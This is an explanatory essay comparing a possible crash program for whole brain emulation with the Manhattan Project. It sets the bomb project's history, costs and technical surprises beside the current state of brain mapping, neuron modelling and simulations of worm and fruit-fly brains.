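# Would a crash program for whole brain emulation resemble the Manhattan Project?

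## What was the Manhattan Project, and why compare brain emulation to it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a working copy of a brain on a computer. Nobody has done it for a human. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) says scientists might re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years and of a human within our lifetime. The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. People who want emulation sooner have occasionally cited the project as a model, thinking that enough money and urgency might produce an emulation as they produced the bomb.

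### Emulation in three steps

The standard account is still Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model of it that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Liu and Writer's *How to upload a mind in three not-so-easy steps*, written for a general audience, divides the work into getting the information out of the brain, converting it into a program, and running the program.

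The scan has to cover a whole human brain, which has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion points of connection, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. A map of all the neurons and their connections is called a connectome. Eon, a company that wants to emulate brains, makes such maps by preserving a brain, swelling the tissue, cutting it into thousands of sections and photographing each one under an array of microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from one image to the next.

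The next step is structure-to-function translation, which means working out how neurons and synapses, the junctions between them, behave in living tissue. An image of dead tissue shows a neuron's shape and which neurons it connects to, but not how the living cell would respond when those neurons fired. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that local rules will be enough. These rules would predict what each small part of the brain does next from its current state and the signals reaching it. If so, people could copy a brain without understanding how the whole brain produces memory or intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a hypothesis, and much depends on it.

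Running the model means applying those rules over and over on a large computer, with some simulated body and surroundings to supply the senses.

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator runs an old computer's programs by reproducing what its processor and memory did, but not the electrical behavior of its circuits. In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal workings that cause them. A chatbot trained to write like a particular person would be at most a simulation of that person. A brain emulation succeeds if it behaves in ways the original might have. It doesn't have to predict the original's behavior perfectly, since brains are noisy and even two copies of one brain would come to behave differently.

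### A crash program

A crash program is a project that accepts waste, duplication and high cost in order to finish as soon as possible. The Manhattan Project is the usual example.

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible. Roosevelt formed an advisory committee, which first met that October, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* He committed to building a bomb only after the United States entered the war in December 1941. He gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, according to Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the US Congress. The Army Corps of Engineers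 ran the work through a new Manhattan Engineer District, commanded by Brigadier General Leslie Groves and named for its first headquarters in New York. The National Park Service gives the project's official dates as June 18, 1942 to August 25, 1947, though the wartime work was over by August 1945.

The bomb could use either of two fuels, uranium 235 or plutonium. Uranium 235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, so engineers had to separate it out. They had to make plutonium in nuclear reactors. Both processes were expensive and unproven, and the project's leaders pursued both. Hanford, in Washington state, made the plutonium. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched the uranium using three methods at once. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

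A crash program's money goes to parallel paths, the strategy of funding several rival methods for one step because nobody knows which will work. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the plants at Oak Ridge, in dollars of the time, at $512 million for gaseous diffusion, $478 million for electromagnetic separation and $16 million for thermal diffusion. A manager trying to limit spending would have run small trials and then built only one plant.

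The Manhattan Project grew very quickly. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, about 22 months after the bomb had been little more than an idea on paper. Many more people worked on the project in total, because turnover was high. Construction at Hanford lost about a fifth of its workers every month. Total hires through 1946 came to around 610,000, and Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 of them were made before the end of the war. Very few of these people were physicists. Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand.

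Stine reports that the project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, against an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Brookings puts the cost through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, including $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge and $390 million for Hanford. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, which gets most of the attention in popular accounts, received $74 million, or about 4 percent. So the Manhattan Project was mostly a program for building and running factories.

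By August 1945 the Manhattan Project had produced four nuclear devices. Los Alamos exploded the first in the New Mexico desert on July 16, in the Trinity test. American aircraft dropped the second on Hiroshima on August 6 and the third on Nagasaki on August 9. The fourth was not used. The two bombings had killed more than 200,000 people by the end of the year. Japan announced its surrender on August 14, under pressure from both the bombings and the Soviet declaration of war.

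### Who has made the comparison

Mostly a small group of enthusiasts, and mostly in passing.

In May 2023, thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire for the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). One of their questions was whether "concerted effort" could significantly speed up emulation. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, presented a plan for emulation, hoping that copies of human minds would be safer than AI built from scratch. The workshop also awarded $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to the projects its participants liked best.

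Later that year the forum user jacobjacob discussed the plan with davidad, Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart in a written dialogue, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*. The plan called for several hundred thousand microscopes. One participant calculated that at one per square meter they would fill a hall about 780 meters on a side, and added, "Very Manhattan Project vibe." The next reply pointed out that Tesla's factory in Nevada is about the same size. A participant also said that an international consortium would probably spread the machines over 10 to 100 sites and create technicians' jobs in each region, an arrangement very different from a secret army project.

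Near the end of the dialogue, under the heading "What would General Groves do?", a participant invited davidad to summon his "inner General Groves" and say what he would do in his first week with $1 billion. The question is good for getting a concrete answer, but it is a loose historical comparison. Groves's project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars by Stine's conversion, more than twenty times the budget in the question. The dialogue's title also uses the word "moonshot", which is associated with the Apollo program.

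Eon promotes the same idea without the Manhattan Project comparison, advertising "an engineering sprint mentality" in contrast to a research program lasting decades. The company says it has already emulated a fruit fly's brain and plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, attended the Foresight workshop, davidad gives him part of the credit for an early cost estimate, and Sandberg advises the company. This overlap is not surprising in such a small field. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the objectives of brain emulation. By comparison, Oak Ridge alone had a population of about 75,000 in 1945.

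People outside this circle have tended to apply the Manhattan label to brain mapping, which is at most the first of the three steps. In 2013, BrainFacts' *A Manhattan Project to Map the Brain* gave a wary account of a proposed $3 billion American program. The program's $300 million a year would pay for more than 700 ordinary research grants, and it was unclear whether the program would add to those grants or replace them.

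Brain projects are compared to Apollo and the Human Genome Project at least as often as to the Manhattan Project. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* covered an effort by an American intelligence research agency to find the brain's algorithms. When the MICrONS project published its map of one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex in 2025, after seven years of work, people also compared it to the moon landings, according to the Allen Institute's *The Digital Brain*.

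No one appears to have compared emulation and the bomb at length, but two pieces of writing come close. One is Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, in which Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 500-person estimate, argues that success depends on "a concerted effort to industrialize the whole pipeline of neuroscience" and complains that the work is scattered across academic labs. He is arguing for an organization like Groves's, though not for Groves's deadline.

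The other is more technical. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios to estimate when emulation might arrive. Sandberg had to guess how long each part of the work would take, and past projects are the natural guide. He was fairly comfortable guessing for scanning, which he regarded as basically engineering and likely to take about a decade from a serious start, as the effort to read the human genome did. He would not name a precedent for translating the scan into a model. He argued that nobody can tell what kind of problem it is until they have solved a good part of it, so "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful."

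This is the most careful writing on the subject by anyone in the field. If Sandberg is right, nobody yet knows enough about the hardest step to say that emulation will resemble the bomb project. His model also doesn't include a government in a hurry. A project in it can spend between $1 million and $1 billion, and only on computers.

### What the comparison takes for granted

An argument from analogy predicts that a new case will have the same result as a past one because the two share certain features. Counting resemblances is a poor way to test it, because the shared features have to be the ones that produced the result. Oak Ridge was huge because separating uranium was slow and difficult, and its size would have been useless if the separated uranium had not exploded. A hall with 600,000 microscopes would look a lot like Oak Ridge, but that resemblance would not show that brain emulation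 would work.

Some American policymakers wanted a Manhattan Project for energy, and Stine's study compared the original project with federal energy research on funding, the sense of threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology. Energy research received more money per year at its height, about $7 billion from 1975 to 1980 compared with an average of $4 billion for the bomb, both in 2008 dollars, although the bomb took a larger share of a smaller economy. Yet most observers have judged the energy programs less successful. Stine emphasized the differences in threat, goal and customer. Fear of a German bomb gave the Manhattan Project one concrete goal, to build a bomb first, and the government itself was the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell on the market.

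Emulation does better than energy on at least one of these counts. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that it had a well-defined goal, and they contrasted it with artificial intelligence, where they saw no clear measure of how far away success was. That is a real point in favor of the comparison, but a clear goal was only part of what made the bomb project work. Anyone who reasons from the bomb to emulation is also assuming four other things, and each could be false while the rest are true:

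- Scientists already know enough. Groves took over a problem in which fission was an established fact and the great expense lay in producing the fuel. The equivalent claim for emulation is that researchers understand neurons well enough for the rest to be engineering.
- Money buys speed. Groves could pay for three enrichment methods at once instead of waiting to learn which was best. An emulation program would need steps that go faster when more teams and more machines work on them.
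- The product is single and decisive. One test in the desert showed that the plutonium bomb worked, and within a month the United States had a weapon that no other country possessed. The counterpart would be a first emulation that plainly works and gives its owner a lead that rivals cannot quickly close.
- An emergency justifies the effort. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", while knowing almost nothing about what they were buying. They did it in the middle of a world war, and a government would need some comparable reason to pay for emulation on those terms.

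## How much of the science was known when the bomb project began?

When Groves took command of the bomb project in September 1942, physicists understood what a bomb depended on and could check much of it in a laboratory. But nobody had produced a chain reaction or separated more than tiny samples of uranium 235, and the only pure plutonium was a microscopic speck that chemists had isolated the month before. Advocates of crash programs sometimes say that the physics was finished by 1942 and only engineering remained, which is about half true.

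### From fission to a bomb that looked possible

A crash program in 1933 would have had nothing to build. Physicists could already split atoms, but only by firing charged particles at them, and only about one particle in a million made a direct hit. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short official history from the Department of Energy, reports that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called hopes of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine".

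In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei struck by neutrons split into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each split released a large amount of energy. Each split also released neutrons, usually two, which might split more nuclei in turn and so start a chain reaction.

A chain reaction did not have to mean a bomb. Nearly all natural uranium is uranium 238, which cannot sustain an explosive reaction, and in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, made the argument that changed minds. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they granted that earlier arguments had seemed to exclude a "super-bomb", but pointed to a possibility they thought everyone had overlooked, a bomb of nearly pure uranium 235.

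Peierls already had a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains that he published the formula in 1939 without numbers because physicists had only rough values for the quantities in it. Early in 1940 he and Frisch put in rough estimates and got about 600 grams. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times as much.

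Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the error to one guess about how readily a fast neutron splits a uranium 235 nucleus. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) identifies two physically wrong assumptions in the memorandum, one of which put the likelihood of fission at twenty times what the measurements of 1940 implied.

Scientists in Britain and the United States soon realized that 600 grams was probably much too low, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). They could improve the estimate by measuring its inputs better. The MAUD Committee, which the British government had set up to study the idea, put the critical mass at ten kilograms in July 1941 and thought a bomb could be ready in about two years. That November a committee of the American National Academy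 of Sciences (1941) gave a range from 2 to 100 kilograms. In March 1943 the physicist Richard Tolman estimated 30 kilograms, give or take 15, for the new laboratory at Los Alamos. The estimates did not all define critical mass in quite the same way, but the overall trend was upward.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Uranium 235 needed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | 10 kg |
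| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg |
| March 1943 | Tolman | 15 to 45 kg |
| Modern value | | about 46 kg |

The project could survive errors like these because the amount of uranium a bomb needed only had to fall somewhere in a wide range. An aircraft could carry a bomb containing a few kilograms of uranium or a few dozen, and a large enough factory could produce either amount, so an error within that range changed the size of the factory. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as previously estimated, and Groves responded by doubling the size of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Nothing would be more fatal to success*, Groves recalls that the amount remained uncertain until shortly before the July 1945 test.

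The early underestimate probably helped, since it made the bomb look easy and led the British to set up the MAUD Committee. An overestimate could have stopped the work. When the German physicist Werner Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he doubted that the weapon was nuclear, because he could not imagine the Americans obtaining the two tons of uranium 235 he thought it required. He had not been consistent about the amount, though. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) describes an anonymous report to the German army in 1942, probably based on his work, that put the amount needed at 10 to 100 kilograms. That is close to the American range of a few months earlier, so an overestimate cannot fully explain why Germany had no bomb.

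### Why a few measurements could settle so much

Making plutonium required a reactor, which physicists then called a pile, and a reactor required a chain reaction in natural uranium. Whether that was possible depended on the multiplication factor, k. Of every 100 free neutrons in a pile, some escape, some are absorbed by other atoms, and some split uranium nuclei and release new neutrons. If there are 105 new neutrons, k is 1.05 and the reaction grows, but if there are only 99, k is 0.99 and the reaction dies out.

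Fermi could estimate k without building a working reactor. In 1941 his group at Columbia University stacked graphite into a cube about eight feet on a side, with seven tons of uranium oxide spaced through it. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to cause fission. The cube was far too small to sustain a reaction, so the group put a neutron source near the bottom, counted neutrons at various points, and compared the counts with those from graphite alone. From this Fermi could calculate k for an infinitely large pile of the same construction.

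That autumn he reported about 0.87, which was too low. Everyone agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise it, but nobody could be certain that they would raise it above 1. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which the government released in August 1945, describes the theory of this kind of reaction as "almost completely understood" by the end of 1941. The uncertainty lay in "the numerical constants and technological possibilities".

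At first, officials could spend little and still learn a good deal about whether the project could succeed. The government's first payment for uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000. A 1941 contract to study beryllium as an alternative to graphite cost $9,500.

The project's leaders went ahead before they had complete proof. In the fall of 1942, Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium works. DuPont pointed out that nobody knew whether the chain reaction would work at all, and it rated the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 as low. On December 1, Groves told the company to start design and construction. The next afternoon, in Chicago, Fermi's group achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. Groves had committed himself only a day before the result, and he had good reason to expect it. Roosevelt approved $500 million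 on December 28.

The bomb itself needed a different reaction, with fast neutrons, for which there was less evidence. FAS's *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of Los Alamos's official history, says that in April 1943 there was "still no absolute experimental confirmation" that the bomb was feasible. Nobody had measured how many neutrons a fast fission released, or how quickly they came out. Too few neutrons, or too long a delay, could in principle have ruled out an efficient explosion. The review describes this as extremely unlikely, and early experiments there gave favorable results.

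The National Academy committee was therefore well placed to judge the odds in November 1941, when it called the bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It thought an all-out effort might produce bombs in three or four years, and the first test came three years and eight months later. Its cost estimate was much less accurate. It expected separating the uranium to cost $50 million to $100 million, but the three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1 billion.

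### Nobody knew how to make the fuel

Uranium 235 and uranium 238 are chemically identical and almost equal in mass, so separating them was slow. In 1940 one electromagnetic laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium 235. By December 1941 Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, had improved the method enough to collect a microgram an hour. At that rate, a kilogram would still have taken more than 100,000 years. Smyth, who took part in the research, had earlier asked the government's uranium committee about using the method on a large scale, and was told that someone had looked into it and found it impossible.

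Expert opinion on the other methods was no more reliable. The MAUD Committee endorsed gaseous diffusion, which separates the isotopes by passing uranium gas through porous barriers, and dismissed everything else, including plutonium. Many American scientists preferred centrifuges. In May 1942 the American leadership was considering gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, the electromagnetic method and plutonium. The scientists in charge could not tell which was most promising, so they recommended pushing all four toward full production.

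The preferred method kept changing after that. Groves and his advisers dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 because the parts kept failing in trial runs. The same month a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first, although the group working on it had not yet produced any uranium 235. By the summer of 1943 nobody had made a satisfactory barrier for the diffusion plant, and Groves reduced its role to supplying partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. The electromagnetic plant's first production unit broke down so badly that Groves shut it down in December 1943.

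The rescue came partly from liquid thermal diffusion, a method that officials had considered and rejected in 1940 and again in 1942. Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy, outside the Manhattan Project. In April 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could feed the electromagnetic plant. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to bring a plant with 2,142 separation columns into operation, compared with the 100 columns in Abelson's plant.

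Groves ended up using several enrichment methods in combination, each making up for weaknesses in another. One of them survived only because the Navy had kept paying for it, so the project did not simply fund every option and keep the best. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) contrasts the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's later submarine missile program. Polaris managers concentrated on controlling the design process, while the bomb project's managers explored several solutions at once because they could not foresee what would go wrong. Modern managers seem to dislike this second approach. Lenfle and Loch, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), report that experienced project managers in their seminars react "with distaste" to the real story.

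The Manhattan Project had good scientific grounds for pursuing several enrichment methods in parallel. By the end of 1941, experimenters had shown on a laboratory scale that both diffusion and centrifuges enriched uranium by about as much as theory predicted. No one yet knew whether a factory could repeat the step thousands of times and run reliably. Groves was choosing among methods that had already worked on a small scale, and he could pay to try all of them on a large one.

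### Two surprises in 1944

DuPont designed the first full-scale reactor at Hanford from what the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* calls an "extremely slender volume of research". Most of that research was barely a year old. The reactor started on September 26, 1944, but its power faded the next day, and nobody present knew why.

They soon found the cause. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the decline, and its shape pointed to radioactive decay, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*. The physicist John Wheeler proposed that fission was producing iodine, which decayed into a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. Fermi calculated that xenon was responsible and that more uranium in the reactor would overcome it. Wheeler had warned beforehand that a fission product might poison the reaction this way, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor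 Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. But the effect was too small to observe in the earlier, weaker reactors, so a pilot plant would not have revealed it.

The fix was possible only because the reactor had room for more fuel. The physicists had thought 1,500 tubes would be enough, but DuPont had built 2,004. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. A DuPont veteran interviewed by the Nuclear Museum remembered going with a colleague, George Graves, to warn a director that the smaller reactor would probably fall short of its intended power. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits another DuPont engineer, Worthington, who insisted on a one-third margin because it was ordinary practice in chemical plants. Some scientists had complained that the company was being too cautious, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The reactor ran steadily only with about 1,950 tubes in use.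 A slightly stronger poison would have made it useless, so the success depended on luck as well as good practice.

The other surprise was worse. Los Alamos had planned to use plutonium in a gun-type weapon, the simpler of its two designs. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had identified plutonium, had warned that some of the plutonium left in a reactor would probably absorb extra neutrons and become a heavier form, plutonium 240, which could set the weapon off too early. In 1944 measurements on plutonium from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge proved him right, and on July 17 the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun.

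Hanford's plutonium could now be used in a bomb only if the other design, implosion, worked. Implosion had been a low priority, and a small group under Seth Neddermeyer had worked on it for months. Interest had grown after the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943, but according to the Department of Energy's online history of the project, an implosion weapon still "looked like a long shot" in mid-1944. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within weeks. Robert Bacher took over a division to design the bomb, and George Kistiakowsky took over another for the explosives.

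On August 7 Groves gave the Army's chief of staff a new timetable. He was fairly confident of having a uranium bomb by August 1, 1945, and promised implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 only if the experiments went well. The Trinity test of an implosion device took place about two weeks after that quarter ended, and the United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima five days after the date Groves had given. The uranium route had given the project a fallback if plutonium failed, and the previously neglected work on implosion made it possible to use a plutonium bomb during the war.

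### A surprise within a theory, and a missing theory

The xenon and the plutonium 240 both disrupted the schedule unexpectedly, but physicists could explain them with the theory they already had. They knew that some nuclei absorb neutrons, that one element can decay into another, and that a nucleus in a reactor can take up an extra neutron. Wheeler had warned of the first problem and Seaborg of the second. Their colleagues didn't know how large the effects would be, but once they had measurements, they could work out what was wrong and what might fix it.

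Only ten years before Hanford, nuclear physicists had also faced a surprise that they lacked the theory to explain. When Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, he split the nucleus without realizing it. Some scientists thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium, while others noticed that the products behaved like much lighter elements. Identifying these products was the field's main work for several years and occupied some of the best laboratories in the world. They had the evidence and the equipment, but did not realize until December 1938 that a nucleus could break in two. Fermi and his colleagues took about a day to explain the surprise at Hanford because they already had the theory they needed.

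A bigger budget in 1935 would have paid for more bombardments and more chemistry, and perhaps someone would have noticed fission sooner, though it is hard to say how much sooner. Nobody could have listed rival solutions to fund in parallel. For emulation, then, whether researchers already have a theory that lets them recognize their mistakes matters more than how many unknowns remain.

Implosion does not fit this division neatly. *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2021) examines the experiments of 1943 to 1945 and finds that the researchers lacked theoretical knowledge, adequate instruments and an organization suited to the problem. So part of the Manhattan Project succeeded despite running ahead of its theory. The gap was narrower than Fermi's in 1934, however. The people at Los Alamos knew what result they wanted and why a chain reaction should follow if they got it, and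 they could run an experiment, see how far it fell short and try again. They still tested the implosion weapon before using it because they trusted it less than the uranium gun, which they used untested.

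## How much of the science needed for emulation is known?

Neuroscientists know roughly what an emulation would need. They can map the wiring of a small brain, and they have had good equations for the firing of a neuron since 1952. But nobody can yet use a scan of a dead brain to calculate how the animal would have behaved, even for a worm with 300 neurons.

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, the roundworm *C. elegans* was the only animal whose nervous system had been completely mapped. Researchers could record a few hundred neurons at once with electrodes, or a few thousand with light. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the best recordings now capture about a hundred times as much data, taking into account both the number of neurons and the sampling speed. Its figures also show that knowledge declines quickly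 as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in about ten animals | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | All imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly (brain) | 140,000 | All, in a female and a male | No cell-by-cell recording of the whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | About 1% |
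| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | Hundreds of cells |

### Wiring and recordings

Mapping the wiring is the part researchers do best. Most maps so far come from electron microscopes, which photograph sections of tissue only tens of nanometers thick. Software then traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading.

John White and colleagues published the first complete map of a nervous system's wiring in 1986. It covered the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and took 15 years, because they traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Their map combined several worms, but researchers have since mapped about ten individual ones. In 2024, the FlyWire project finished mapping the brain of a female fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and more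 than 50 million synapses. Proofreading that map took 33 person-years.

The same methods work on mammals, where the obstacle is mostly scale. The cubic millimeter of mouse cortex that the MICrONS project mapped contains about 120,000 neurons, and by January 2025 proofreaders had corrected the axons, or output fibers, of about 1,700 of them. A piece of human cortex of similar size contains about 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders had finished 104 when the map was published.

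Even finished maps often miss some gap junctions, which are hard to see. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much of that difference affects behavior. A rough map may be good enough if most of the difference is noise, but if it reflects individual experience, proofreading errors could erase information that an emulation is meant to copy.

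Activity in a living brain is harder to measure than wiring, and without recordings of it nobody can check whether a model is right. The usual method is calcium imaging, in which researchers engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's individual neurons at once. The best recordings of the worm capture about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely, according to Asimov Press. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

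Zebrafish larvae are transparent, which makes their neurons easier to film. Researchers have filmed more than 70,000 neurons in a larva, but only at about one frame a second, and the fastest neurons fire roughly a hundred times a second. A newer method, voltage imaging, can take more than 200 readings a second, but so far it has covered only a quarter to a third of the brain, in a single fish.

Mouse brain tissue scatters light so strongly that microscopes can't resolve single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimeters. Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. This is probably the most important limit in the field. Anyone emulating a mammal will have to infer most of the brain's activity from its structure, because they won't have a full recording to fit the model to.

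### From a scan to a working neuron

The equations for a single neuron are in good shape. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the cell's membrane acts like a capacitor that slowly loses its charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

V is the voltage across the membrane, V_rest is its resting value, I is the current coming in from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Simulating a millisecond of one neuron this way takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations. The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 also track the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, and they can take more than a thousand operations for the same millisecond. Still more detailed models divide the neuron into compartments, so that one branch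 can behave differently from another.

Finding the right values for these equations is much harder. An image of dead tissue doesn't show R or τ. Researchers can adjust the values until a model matches a recording, but a good match doesn't show that the values are correct, because very different values often fit equally well.

Researchers don't know how detailed an emulation's equations need to be. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. Most participants at the workshop behind their roadmap guessed that emulation would need something between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that also simulates the chemistry inside cells, which is a very wide range. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open.

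Some of the missing numbers depend on which receptors and channels a neuron has, and the grayscale images from electron microscopes reveal little about these. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses, and it lets researchers label particular proteins with colored tags. In 2024, Kang and colleagues imaged more than 20 proteins in one specimen of mouse brain, but no one has done this across a whole mouse brain.

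In 2021 Holler and colleagues recorded signals passing between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope. They found that the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. If that holds throughout the brain, researchers could estimate synaptic strength, one of the most important numbers for emulation, from ordinary electron microscope images alone. The study tested one area of the cortex, though, and strength is only one of a synapse's properties.

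A 2023 experiment on worms is less encouraging. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the wiring diagram, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside synapses. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, and the worm has more than 300 kinds. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

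Plasticity, the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns and remembers, is the least understood part of the science. Researchers have workable equations for changes that fade within seconds, such as a synapse weakening as it runs short of transmitter. The best-known rule for lasting changes is that a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. This simple rule doesn't account for the effects of bursts or firing rate. Better rules are hard to find because the changes unfold over hours or days, through chains of chemical reactions that are difficult to watch in living tissue. A scan can at best show what past learning did to a brain, not how the next experience would change it.

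### What the best models can do

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system for forty years and have tried to simulate the worm for nearly as long. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a model whose simulated neurons drive a simulated body but receive no feedback from it. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds that feedback. Its virtual worm has 96 muscles and zigzags toward an attractive chemical much as a real worm does.

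BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each with many compartments and up to 14 types of ion channel. Zhao and colleagues checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings of real cells and estimated the rest from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses by computer until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. So the model shows that a network with the worm's wiring can be tuned to produce one realistic behavior, but not that the worm's behavior can be predicted from a scan.

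Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks predicted activity at most about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting about nine times as many time steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Learning a brain from its activity alone looks impractical even for a brain as small as a worm's.

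The best evidence so far that wiring explains much of how a brain works comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They modeled every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. To set the strength of each connection, they multiplied its number of synapses in the map by one constant for the entire brain, then made the result positive if the sending neuron probably excites others and negative if it probably inhibits them.

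That constant was the only number they fitted. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second drove a feeding muscle's motor neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. Then they activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, mostly on feeding and antenna grooming. The model's predictions were right in 91 percent of 164 tests. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

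This is an impressive result for such a crude model. Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 survey and, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose, owns a stake in Eon, so the model's omissions deserve scrutiny. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. The model has no gap junctions or plasticity, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals. The tests covered short chains of cause and effect in circuits that are much the same in every fly, and none involved memory.

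In 2026 a new map of a male fly's central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons, reached a much larger audience. The Janelia Research Campus made it with help from Google. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. People soon posted videos of "fly brains" playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

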